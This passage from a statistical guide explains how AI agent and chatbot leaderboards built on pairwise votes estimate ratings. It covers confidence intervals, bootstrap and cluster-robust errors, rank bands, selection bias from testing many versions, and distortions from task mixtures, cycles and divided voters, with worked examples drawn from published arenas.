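| Schedule | Standard error, best-measured pair | Standard error, worst-measured pair |
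|---|---|---|
| Every pair meets 20 times | 49 | 49 |
| Four agents each meet the fifth 50 times | 49 | 69 |
| Each agent meets the next in a chain 50 times | 49 | 98 |

In the full round-robin, the 20 direct comparisons between two agents would alone give a standard error of 78 points for their rating gap, and including indirect comparisons through other agents reduces it to 49. In general, if m evenly matched agents all meet each other r times, the joint fit measures each gap as precisely as r × m/2 direct comparisons would.

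Close pairs give the most information per comparison, but they need the most comparisons because a small gap is hard to distinguish from zero. Plomecka and colleagues' Game Arena scheduler therefore calculates from the fit how confidently two models can be ranked, and cuts the pair's quota of games once that confidence passes 95%. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

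The scheduler was tested by replaying a finished chess tournament in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. It stopped after 1,462 games on average. Among pairs within 40 points, it reproduced the order from the full tournament 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly. Its ratings were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 36.2 points instead of 34.1. Concentrating games on close pairs is therefore more useful for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them.

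### Intervals from the curvature of the likelihood

If the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, strengths slightly away from the best fit make the votes much less probable, so the votes pin the strengths down well. A flat peak leaves them uncertain. Newton's method already calculates this curvature in the table H, and the interval takes four more steps:

1. Invert H. Each diagonal entry of the result is the variance of one agent's strength. The other entries are covariances, which measure how the errors of two agents move together.
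2. Remove the part of the variance that comes from shifting all the strengths together.
3. Take the square root of each diagonal entry to get a standard error.
4. Multiply by 1.96 and by 173.7 to get the half-width in rating points.

Step 2 matters because only the tiny penalty fixes the zero in Kovuru and Jannu's fit of five agents, and skipping this step would produce intervals of about ±4,800 points. With it, their 211 invented votes give these results, moved here to a centre of 1500:

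| Agent | Comparisons | Standard error of strength | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 0.196 | 1640 | 1573 to 1706 |
| B | 87 | 0.181 | 1550 | 1488 to 1611 |
| C | 87 | 0.179 | 1492 | 1431 to 1553 |
| D | 82 | 0.187 | 1441 | 1377 to 1505 |
| E | 80 | 0.199 | 1377 | 1309 to 1445 |

These intervals are for each agent's rating relative to the average of the five. A different anchor would change them, even with the same votes. If agent E's rating were fixed at zero, its interval would have no width, and the other four intervals would include the uncertainty about E. The standard error of the difference between two agents' ratings does not depend on the anchor.

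The curvature method is fast because it needs only one fit. It treats ties as being as variable as decisive votes, so its intervals are somewhat too wide where ties are common. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that votes are independent.

### Intervals from the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the variation by imitating new rounds of voting:

1. From the n votes, draw n at random with replacement, so that some votes appear more than once and others not at all.
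2. Refit the model to the drawn votes and record every rating.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each agent, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its recorded ratings.

Wang and colleagues use 1,000 bootstrap rounds for Computer Agent Arena, and Diao and colleagues use 2,000 for their video-making agents. *Remote Labor Index* uses 100, so each end of its intervals depends on the two or three most extreme fits on that side. The bootstrap accounts for ties automatically, and its intervals can be longer on one side of the estimate than the other.

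The bootstrap works badly for agents with very one-sided records. An agent that has won every comparison also wins every comparison in every resample, so the bootstrap never shows how a loss would change its rating. If an agent has lost exactly once, about 37% of the resamples leave that loss out, and in those the penalty alone determines how high the agent's estimated strength goes.

Plomecka and colleagues calculate the shift that anchors their published scale once, from the original fit, and apply it to every resample. If they reset the weakest model to 0 in each resample, its rating would appear to have no uncertainty.

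### Votes that are not independent

One person usually casts several votes, and that person's tastes affect all of them. Suppose ten people each compare A with B ten times. Five of them prefer A in eight comparisons out of ten, and the other five prefer it in two out of ten, so A wins 50 of the 100 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives a standard error of 35 points. But the result depends heavily on which ten people voted. Replacing one B-leaning voter with an A-leaning one would have given A 56 votes.

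A cluster-robust standard error allows for this by working with whole voters, called clusters. For two agents, the calculation is:

1. For each voter, subtract the number of wins the model expected A to get from the number A got. Here the result is +3 for five voters and −3 for the other five.
2. Square these differences and add them up, which gives 90.
3. Multiply by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of voters. This corrects for having few of them, and gives 100.
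4. Take the square root and divide by n p(1 − p), which is 25. The standard error is 0.4, or 69 points.

The standard error has doubled, so the hundred votes give only as much precision as 25 independent votes. If each voter's differences had been small and random, the squares would have added up to about 25, and the method would have agreed with the simple formula. With many agents, each voter has a list of differences, one per agent. The matrix version of the method is called a sandwich estimator because it places the voters' contributions between two copies of the inverse of H.

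The method needs many voters. Kovuru and Jannu publish no interval unless the voters outnumber the strengths being estimated, so they would have published none for their example if three people had cast all 211 votes. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generation models, would just meet this requirement, with 2,696 votes on six models from seven people. However, its published intervals come from resampling single votes, so they reflect how the ratings might vary if the same seven people voted again, but give little indication of how the ratings might vary with seven other people.

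Comparisons that share a task can also be dependent, because a task that suits agent A helps A in every vote on it. The dependence is stronger when the platform reuses trajectories. In the study by Diao and colleagues, each agent made one video per task and voters compared it with videos from different rivals, so one unlucky video could lose several comparisons. Their bootstrap resamples comparisons separately, which treats them as independent.

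In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for tasks that share footage when they calculate intervals for their human-assisted reference solutions. Their benchmark, Video2World, gives an agent a video of a person or robot handling objects, and the agent writes a simulation that reproduces the scene. Some clips are used for two different robot bodies, so 189 clips yield 222 tasks. To calculate the intervals, they resample clips and keep all tasks made from the same clip together. They also keep together clips cut from the same original recording of furniture assembly.

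In a follow-up analysis by Tang and colleagues, nine agents succeeded in 24.3% of 177 attempts at 20 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 31%. Tang and colleagues instead resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together, and got an interval of 14.9% to 34.6%, which is more than 50% wider. The 177 attempts therefore give about as much information about the success rate as 73 independent ones would. This example concerns success rates rather than ratings, but votes on shared tasks lose information in the same way.

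Video2World also has human ratings, from 243 judgments by 12 people on 39 cases, or about six judgments per case and twenty per person. Resampling whole cases would show how the ratings might change with new videos, but not how they might change with different people. To show both, an analyst would have to resample people as well as cases.

The right unit to resample is therefore whatever would be new if someone repeated the study. *Remote Labor Index* compares agents on a fixed collection of freelance projects and resamples the projects. On CoArena, each task appears only once, so grouping votes by task would be the same as resampling individual votes. Kovuru and Jannu group them by voter instead. Computer Agent Arena's 2,201 votes came from 1,058 people, about two each, so grouping by voter would probably make less difference there.

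Grouping can also make intervals narrower. Game Arena plays many games in mirrored pairs, where two models swap seats and replay the same random deal. Good cards help one model in the first game and its opponent in the second, so the total over both games varies less than it would with separate deals. When Plomecka and colleagues grouped the games in each mirrored pair, the intervals shrank by about 12% in a bargaining game and 10% in poker.

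Counting one result several times makes intervals too narrow. In Game Arena's team games, two copies of one model play two copies of another, so a single result could be recorded four times. Entering all four records would have cut the average width of the published intervals from 13.8 points to 12.7. The scheduler did count all four, and in simulations of one team game its conclusions were wrong for 1.68% of the pairs it treated as settled, compared with 0.26% when each game counted once.

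### What overlapping intervals mean

Readers often treat two agents as tied if their intervals overlap. *WorldJen* does this with three of its six models. But the intervals describe each agent separately, and the question is whether the gap between them could be zero. The variance of the gap is

V = Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ are the variances of the two strengths and Cᵢⱼ is their covariance.

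Overlap between two agents' rating intervals does not show whether the votes are enough to tell which agent is better. In the five-agent example, the intervals for B and D overlap between 1488 and 1505, but their gap is 109 points with a standard error of 51, so the interval for the gap runs from 10 to 209 and excludes zero. The intervals for A and B also overlap. Their gap is 90 points with a standard error of 50, so the interval for the gap runs from −9 to 188 and includes zero, and the votes are not enough to tell which is better.

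If two agents' 95% rating intervals do not overlap, the 95% interval for the gap between their ratings excludes zero, because the standard error of the gap is never larger than the sum of the two ratings' standard errors. If the intervals overlap, the gap's interval has to be calculated separately. A platform could publish the standard error of the gap for every pair, or let readers select two agents and see the interval for their gap.

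Testing many pairs of agents can also produce false positives. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would still look different at the 95% level by chance. Anyone who searches a leaderboard for significant gaps therefore needs a stricter threshold, such as one set by the Holm–Bonferroni correction that Wang and colleagues apply.

### Rank bands

A rank can be uncertain even when the rating is precise. GPT-5.4's interval on the Game Arena leaderboard is only 12 points wide, but other models have ratings so close to its own that its rank is unclear. Gemini 4 Carbon has a wider interval, of 15 points, but is clearly first because it leads by 63 points.

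One way to get a rank band is by simulation. Kovuru and Jannu draw a random rating for each agent from a normal distribution, with the agent's estimated rating as the mean and its standard error as the standard deviation. They then rank the agents by these draws and repeat the process 2,000 times. Each agent's band covers the middle 95% of its 2,000 ranks.

Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, calculates its bands directly from the rating intervals. Each model has a raw rank, which is its position by rating, and a rank spread:

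- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

Applied to the five agents, the two methods give:

| Agent | Raw rank | Simulated band | Arena's rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
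| C | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

The spreads are wider because they combine the worst cases for every agent at once. Agent B falls to fourth only if its own rating is at the bottom of its interval while the ratings of A, C and D are at the top of theirs. Counting only the rivals whose rating difference from an agent has an interval that excludes zero gives the same bands as the simulation in this case.

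Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is even looser than checking whether their intervals overlap. A and C would count as tied because both could rank second, even though A's whole interval lies above C's.

The simulated bands have a small error in the other direction because Kovuru and Jannu draw each rating separately, ignoring the covariances. In a fit centred on the average, this makes the bands too narrow, not too wide as they say. The ratings have to add up to a fixed total, so if A's is too high, the others are too low on average. Including the covariances raises the standard error of the gap between A and B from 46 points to 50, and lowers A's chance of being first from 97.3% to about 96%. Drawing all the ratings together, with their covariances, would fix this.

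Wang and colleagues say they rank agents by the lower end of the interval, which favours agents with many votes. Their published table does not seem to follow this rule. OpenCUA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both have a rating of 1023, but OpenCUA is listed higher even though it has 109 votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 425. With about a quarter of the votes, OpenCUA should have an interval about twice as wide, so its lower end should be further down.

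### Checking a claim about sample size

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. Wang and colleagues report that in a simulation with varying sample sizes, the power to detect a 50-point gap was above 90% with typical data (more than 200 votes per pair).

The paper's appendix uses different assumptions. It reports power of about 0.90 to detect a 50-point gap, equivalent to a 57% win rate, with 1,661 votes in the whole dataset and a 5% significance level. It does not describe a simulation or specify how the votes are divided among pairs. The 1,661 votes match an earlier stage of the project, since a chart in the same paper shows eight agents with 3,322 appearances in total, two per vote.

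The standard error formula gives the power for any number of direct comparisons:

| Direct comparisons | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 50-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 61 | 13% |
| 200 | 25 | 52% |
| 520 | 15 | 90% |
| 1,661 | 9 | over 99.9% |

With 200 votes, a true gap of 50 points is about two standard errors, almost exactly the threshold for significance, so the estimated gap is not significant nearly half the time. About a third of the votes on Computer Agent Arena are ties, which reduce the variation in outcomes. Allowing for this raises the chance of detecting the gap to about 70%, still well short of 90%.

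The dataset averages 33 votes per pair, far fewer than 200. An agent would need 2,200 votes to have met all eleven opponents 200 times, and no agent has more than 533.

The joint fit compensates for much of the shortage of direct votes on each pair, because it also uses votes on other pairs. By the rule for a balanced schedule, 33 votes on each pair of twelve agents give about as much information about one pair as 200 direct votes would, so the power for a typical pair is again between 50% and 70%. Power is lower for pairs whose agents have few votes. GPT-5 and OpenCUA have fewer than 110 votes each, and the standard error of the gap between their ratings is probably over 40 points.

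Two other claims in the appendix are hard to reconcile with these numbers. The first is that the intervals for the top two agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do not overlap. The two are 27 points apart, and with 416 and 507 votes, their intervals should extend more than 20 points either way, even after allowing for ties, so they should overlap. The second is that 95% of the pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but 15 of the 66 pairs in the published table are less than 50 points apart.

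The broad order of the leaderboard is much more certain than these details. Claude Sonnet 4 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 338 points, which is many times larger than any plausible standard error.

### The best of several versions

Standard errors apply to an agent that the developer chose before seeing the votes. They do not account for the bias described earlier, which arises when a developer tests several versions and keeps only the one with the highest rating.

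Suppose ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 20 points, which takes about 300 comparisons per version. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should score about 31 points too high:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, with a standard error of 20 |
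|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 37 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and in direct proportion to the standard error. With 3,000 comparisons per version, the rating of the best of ten would be only about 10 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, luck explains less of the top-rated version's lead.

In April 2025 this practice led to a dispute over Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the platform let a few large developers test many private versions and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Its operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing, and that the process was not unfair to other developers just because one chose to submit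 more.

Selection inflates a rating even when everyone has the same access, so the reply about equal access does not address this bias. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors too high. The platform can remove the bias by rating the chosen version only on votes collected after the developer chooses it.

The same effect occurs in a milder form when nobody withdraws anything. The agent at the top of a close leaderboard is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so its rating will tend to fall as votes accumulate. In the chess tournament that Plomecka and colleagues replayed, the top two models finished 6.7 points apart after 680 games each, and the interval for that gap was −62 to 67.

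## One strength per agent: varied tasks, divided voters and cycles

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a single strength for all tasks, voters and opponents. Confidence intervals show how much ratings would vary with new votes if the model were right. If an agent is good at some tasks and poor at others, or if voters want different things, more votes make its rating more precise without making it a better description of the agent.

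### Ratings depend on the mix of tasks

Suppose agent A beats agent B in 90% of comparisons on coding tasks and 30% of comparisons on browsing tasks. A's overall win rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of task is:

| Share of coding tasks | A's overall win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 80% | 78% | 220 |
| 50% | 60% | 70 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
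| 20% | 42% | −56 |
| 0% | 30% | −147 |

The two agents are the same in every row, but A leads by 220 points on a platform whose users mostly write code and trails by 56 on one whose users mostly browse.

With 80% coding tasks, the pooled votes give an overall lead of 220 points, while the weighted average of the leads in the two categories (382 and −147) is 276. They differ because pooling averages the win rates, and a rating gap is a nonlinear function of the win rate.

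Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a real example from chatbots. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts on its leaderboard and reasoning 4%. Versions of Claude with extended thinking did better on difficult prompts than versions without it, but those prompts were too rare to give the thinking versions a consistent overall advantage. A leaderboard with a larger share of difficult prompts could have ranked them higher.

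### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Pooling can distort the rating gaps even if no agent is better than another on one kind of task and worse on another. In an example with three agents, A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 on half the tasks and B beats C at 9 to 1, so A beats C at 81 to 1. The other tasks are so easy, or so hard, that all three agents do equally well and the votes split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right within each half.

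In the pooled votes, A beats B 70% of the time (the average of 90% and 50%), and B beats C equally often. Each has odds of 7 to 3, so the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. The true figure is 74.4%, the average of 98.8% and 50%.

The fitted gap between A and C therefore depends on which pairs the platform compares:

| Comparisons | A's lead over C |
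|---|---|
| Only A with B and B with C, equally often | 294 |
| Every pair equally often | 227 |
| Only A with C | 185 |

The fit approaches these values as votes accumulate, so more votes would not bring them together. Indirect evidence is one of the model's main advantages when votes are scarce, but here it inflates A's lead by more than 100 points.

### Cycles

Three agents could also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the platform compares every pair equally often, each agent wins half its comparisons and the fit gives all three a rating of 1500. The model then predicts a 50–50 split for every pair instead of the actual 70–30.

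An uneven schedule turns the cycle into a ranking. With 100 comparisons of A and B, and ten of each other pair, A wins 73 of its 110 comparisons, B wins 37 of 110 and C wins 10 of 20. The fit gives:

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| A | 1562 |
| C | 1500 |
| B | 1438 |

If the platform had compared B and C 100 times instead, B would be first with 1562 and C last with 1438, so the order depends entirely on how the pairs are sampled. The confidence intervals would not reveal this, because the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 35 points, which makes A's 124-point lead look secure.

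A mixture of tasks can cause a cycle. Suppose A is best at spreadsheets, followed by B and then C. For browsing the order is B, C, A, and for coding it is C, A, B. If the three kinds of task are equally common and the better agent always wins, A beats B on spreadsheets and coding, B beats C on spreadsheets and browsing, and C beats A on browsing and coding. Each of these wins occurs in two-thirds of the pair's comparisons. Three equal groups of voters with these preferences would produce the same result.

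Two-thirds is also the largest majority that all three pairs in a cycle can share if each voter ranks the agents in a consistent order, because at most two of the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true in any one order. A true cycle at 70% needs another explanation, such as voters who judge different pairs by different criteria. They might compare A and B on accuracy, B and C on speed, and C and A on tidiness.

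### Checking the fit pair by pair

These problems show up only in the results of individual pairs. For a pair that met n times, you can test the model by subtracting the predicted number of wins, nP, from the observed number and dividing by √(nP(1 − P)). A value beyond about ±2 suggests that the model is wrong for that pair, though a large leaderboard will have a few such values by chance.

Squaring these values and adding them up tests the whole fit. If the model is right, the total should be near the number of pairs minus the number of free strengths. Kovuru and Jannu's example uses invented votes on five agents, which form ten pairs and have four free strengths, so the total should be around 6. It is actually 0.8, and real votes that followed the model would match its predictions this closely only about 1% of the time.

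Adding up the log odds around the loop tests for a cycle more directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the cycle with the uneven schedule, each is ln(7/3) = 0.847, so they add up to 2.54. The variance of each log odds, the square of the standard error given earlier, is 0.048 for the pair with 100 comparisons and 0.476 for each of the other two. The variances add up to 1.00, so the total log odds is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, enough to reject the model at the 5% level.

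The same test can detect the error from pooling easy and hard tasks, but it needs far more data. If every pair of agents is compared equally often, the test needs about 18 comparisons per pair for an 80% chance of detecting the 70% cycle, and about 290 per pair to detect the pooling error. Computer Agent Arena averages 33 per pair, so the test could find a strong cycle among its agents but would probably miss milder distortions.

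### Separate fits by category

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate model to the votes for each kind of task, as chatbot leaderboards often do and as Computer Agent Arena does for types of computer task. Each agent then has one rating per category, and its ratings can vary freely across categories to fit the votes.

The cost is precision. With 100 comparisons of A and B in the first example, 80 on coding and 20 on browsing, the results would be:

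| Votes used | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 220 | 138 to 302 |
| 80 on coding | 382 | 255 to 508 |
| 20 on browsing | −147 | −313 to 19 |

The votes clearly show that A is ahead on coding and that its lead over B depends on the task, since the lead differs by 529 points between coding and browsing, with a standard error of 107. They do not quite show that B is better at browsing. Rating twelve agents separately in four categories requires 44 free strengths instead of 11. If Computer Agent Arena's votes were spread evenly over four categories, each pair of agents would have about eight votes per category.

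Ratings of robot-control models need categories for robot bodies as well as tasks. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on a small desktop arm, a research arm, a two-armed robot and a walking humanoid. It collected 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. In a separate track, it fine-tuned five robot-control models on 100 demonstrations of each task and measured their performance. GR00T N1.7 led on the small arm, while π0.5 led on the research arm and the two-armed robot.

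Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the models' rankings on different robots. Unrelated rankings would average 0.25 for four robots and 0.33 for three, so the rankings agreed no more than expected by chance. The tasks also differed between robots, so the disagreement could come from the tasks or the robots' bodies. Either way, an overall rating would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular robot.

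A separate leaderboard for each robot would need many trials. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled pairs uniformly, their ranking from the blinded comparisons needed roughly 1,000 evaluations to reach about 90% agreement with the full-data ranking. Choosing more informative pairs reduced the number of evaluations to between 400 and 500.

A compromise is to give each agent one overall strength plus an adjustment for each category, with a penalty that pulls the adjustments towards zero. An agent's rating in a category then stays close to its overall strength when the category has few votes, and can move further away as votes accumulate.

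### RoboArena's model of tasks

RoboArena is the most ambitious attempt to build task differences into the ratings of agents. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, compared seven robot policies, which are AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. People at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, made 612 comparisons. For each one:

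1. A central server chose two policies at random and gave the voter only their network addresses, so that the voter did not know which policies they were.
2. The voter arranged a scene and wrote an instruction, such as closing a drawer or putting tape in it.
3. The policies attempted the task one after the other, and the voter restored the scene between attempts.
4. The voter gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy was better and explained why.

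Voters could choose any task and scene. Atreya and colleagues argue that the ordinary model treats the effects of these choices as noise, even though very easy or very hard tasks provide little evidence about which policy is better, and a specialised policy may win only on its own kind of task.

Adding a term for task difficulty to the ordinary formula would change nothing, because an effect shared by both agents cancels out. RoboArena's extended model avoids this by assuming that each policy solves or fails the task independently, and that A wins when A solves it and B does not:

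P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)]

The sum covers 60 hidden task types. νₜ is how common type t is, τₜ is its difficulty, and ψ_A,ₜ is how much better or worse A does on that type than expected from its overall strength.

A task's difficulty changes how often a comparison produces a winner, but only the ψ terms can change which policy is better. Suppose A has strength 1 and B has strength 0, with no adjustments. Exactly one policy succeeds 53% of the time on a task of difficulty 0.5, but only 6% of the time on a much easier task of difficulty −3, because both usually succeed. On both tasks, when exactly one policy succeeds, the odds that it is A are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

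The fitting program alternates between two steps. It uses the current values to estimate the probability that each comparison belongs to each task type, then updates the strengths, difficulties and adjustments with these probabilities as weights. It infers the types only from the verdicts, not from the written instructions.

The model has 548 parameters: 7 strengths, 60 difficulties, 60 frequencies, 420 adjustments and a tie parameter. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and without information about the tasks, the verdicts amount to counts of wins, losses and ties for each pair. These counts provide 42 independent proportions, far too few to determine 548 parameters. The fitted values must therefore also depend on the penalties, the starting values and the point at which the program stops.

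The formulas for wins, losses and ties also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If two policies each solve 90% of the tasks of some type, the model gives each a 9% chance of winning and a tie at most an 18% chance, so the total is at most 36%. The method may still produce good rankings, but its 60 task types should not be taken as a finding about the tasks.

### How well RoboArena's rankings matched the reference

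After each comparison, the voters also ran the other five policies on the same task. This gave 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts, and Atreya and colleagues used the average progress scores as a reference ranking. They compared it with several ways of ranking the policies from the two attempts in each comparison, and with a conventional test that ran each policy 44 times on a fixed set of 17 tasks:

| Method | Correlation with the reference | Average rank violation |
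|---|---|---|
| Conventional test on fixed tasks | 0.69 | 13 |
| Sequential Elo | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Extended model with task terms | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Average progress score | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The last column measures how large the ranking's mistakes are. Each policy's error is the largest difference in reference score between it and any policy ranked in the wrong order relative to it. The column gives the average error over all policies, so lower is better.

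Most of the improvement came from using varied tasks instead of fixed ones and fitting the votes jointly, while the task terms added little. The reference also favours the methods based on RoboArena's own data, because it uses the same tasks and includes the same attempts. It especially favours the average progress score, which measures the same thing as the reference. Preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, often because both policies made equal progress but one was quicker or got there on the first try.

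The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because they depend little on the order of the top six of the seven policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports average progress on RoboArena tasks of 5% for the worst policy and between 35% and 46% for the other six. A ranking method that found the worst policy but reversed the order of the other six, swapping their scores accordingly, would still have a correlation of 0.89.

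Badithela and colleagues also checked whether the rankings stayed the same as RoboArena collected more data. The extended model ranked the policy PG-FSQ first with 2,450 trials and π0-FAST first with 5,106. The ordinary model with Davidson's treatment of ties, which RoboArena's live leaderboard now uses, ranked π0-FAST first both times, but its order of the policies below also changed.

Their own method, AnyRank, declares one policy better than another only when the evidence is strong enough, and limits the chance of any wrong declaration to 10%. With all 5,106 trials, it separated the bottom two policies from the rest but could not order the top five. Changes in the Bradley–Terry rankings are expected for policies this close together, so they are evidence against publishing a bare order but not against the model itself. Rank bands would have shown most of these policies as tied.

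Another of their results is more worrying for the extended model. A version that also used progress scores ranked the policy PG-Diff above π0 when the fit included four policies. Adding three more policies reversed that order, even though the data on PG-Diff and π0 hadn't changed. Badithela and colleagues call the second order incorrect because they take average progress as the truth. Even without that assumption, the reversal shows how sensitive the extra terms are to which other policies are in the fit.

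### Adding covariates

A covariate is a measured feature of a comparison, such as the difference in length between two answers. In the logistic regression described earlier, each covariate is one more column, and the win probability becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + γx)

where x is the covariate and γ is its effect. The strengths then describe how the agents would compare if x were zero.

Scale AI uses covariates for the differences in length, formatting and loading time. It also includes a constant and a term for whether the voter was already talking to one of the models. With the three style covariates, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

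Covariates need much less data than separate fits because each adds only one number for the whole leaderboard. But the difference in the feature between two agents has to vary across their comparisons. If A's answers were always 500 words longer than B's, and neither was compared with any other agent, no one could tell from the votes whether people preferred A or longer answers.

A platform also has to decide which features' effects to remove from the ratings. Scale AI found that voters tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly, and suggests that they may associate waiting with careful thought. A covariate for running time can adjust for this preference, but if an agent takes longer because it checks its work, the covariate also removes credit for part of what makes it better. The adjusted rating shows how the agents would compare at equal speed, though people may not use them that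 way.

Covariates can describe the tasks when the two sides face tasks of different difficulty. RedTeam Arena uses the extended model of Angelopoulos and colleagues to rate players, AI models and target phrases together. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a penalty when the statistical model has several components, because many sets of strengths may otherwise fit a small number of votes equally well.

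Ameli and colleagues instead let the noise in different chatbots' performances be correlated. Comparisons between two similar chatbots are then less noisy, so even a small difference in strength gives one of them a high win rate. This relaxes the rule that odds multiply, but the model still cannot represent a cycle, because the chatbot with the higher average performance always has the better chance of winning. A full set of covariances for 129 chatbots would also have 8,385 entries, so Ameli and colleagues use a simplified structure with fewer parameters.

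### Voters with different tastes

Voters can differ as much as tasks do. One person may want an agent to ask before spending money, while another finds every question a nuisance. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single ranking misrepresents groups of voters who differ in this way, and illustrates this with six chatbots, a to f, and two imaginary populations.

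In the first population, 60% of users rank the chatbots in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten equal groups with varied rankings, but every group ranks f fourth. For every pair of chatbots, exactly 60% of users in each population prefer the alphabetically earlier one. Both populations therefore produce the same votes and the same Bradley–Terry ranking of a, b, c, d, e, f.

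Suppose each user tries the top three chatbots. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite among a, b and c. In the first, 40% of users find only the three they like least. Replacing c with f would give this group its favourite, and the majority would still have theirs.

With enough votes, comparing predicted and observed win rates for each pair would show that the model fits badly. If every pair is compared equally often, the model rates agent a about 118 points above agent f and predicts that a wins 66% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. For neighbours such as a and b, it predicts 53%. But this check gives the same result for both populations, so it cannot show whether a large group of voters has opposite tastes. The platform would need to know how the same person votes on several pairs to find that out.

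Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A top-k list of chatbots is locally stable if, for every chatbot outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that chatbot to everything on the list. In the first population, the list a, b, f is locally stable, but a, b, c is not, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit is a third.

Their remedy builds a list in rounds. A sample of users each compare several pairs of chatbots. The first round picks chatbots that suit many of these users, and later rounds pick chatbots for users whom the earlier picks served poorly. To get a full ranking, one version joins separate lists of increasing length, and the other adds one chatbot per round.

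The proven guarantee is weak. For a list of k chatbots, the share of users who prefer the same excluded chatbot could be as high as about 16/k, rather than 1/k. For the ranking made from lists that double in length, the bound is about 64/k. On a leaderboard of 20, the ranking's bound is always above 100%, and so is the 16/k bound for any list shorter than 16, so in these cases the bounds guarantee nothing.

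The better evidence comes from a simulation by Haghtalab and colleagues. They took 20 leading chatbots from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, and created imaginary users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When tastes within a category were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the standard for the top four and top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it always passed. Both of their methods passed in every case. The problem can therefore arise with realistic differences between categories, but the simulation is built on assumed clusters and does not measure how divided real users are.

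The remedy would be difficult to apply to agents. The number of comparisons each person must make grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and the platform cannot reuse existing votes because it must choose the comparisons as voting proceeds. Computer Agent Arena received about two votes per person, and each vote took about 15 minutes of machine time. Even on Scale AI's much faster chatbot platform, about 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer. A platform would probably have to pay a panel of regular voters.

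The new ranking also has no ratings. A chatbot may rank second because it suits a minority that the top-ranked chatbot does not, even if most people prefer the fifth-ranked chatbot to it. Such a list is useful to someone who will try several agents, but estimating how often one agent beats another still requires the votes on that pair.

### A single rating as an average

A single rating can still be useful when the model is wrong. If A wins 90% of coding comparisons and 30% of browsing comparisons, and the platform's tasks are 80% coding and 20% browsing, A wins 78% of comparisons overall. That is the right figure for someone whose work has the same mix. Similarly, an average over voters is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers A.

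If every pair of agents is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order by share of comparisons won, even if the model's assumptions are false. This is because the fit matches each agent's expected wins to its observed wins, and a higher-rated agent always has more expected wins. In the 70% cycle, the three equal ratings correctly show that each agent wins half its comparisons against the other two.

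This defence needs a balanced schedule, or weights that make up for an unbalanced one. Chatbot Arena's method, as Haghtalab and colleagues describe it, divides each vote's term in the log-likelihood by the probability of selecting that pair. In the cycle with 100 comparisons of one pair and ten of each of the other two, each of those 20 votes then counts ten times as much as one of the 100, and all three ratings return to 1500. The standard error of the gap between A and B rises from about 35 points to 52, because the result now depends heavily on the 20 votes.

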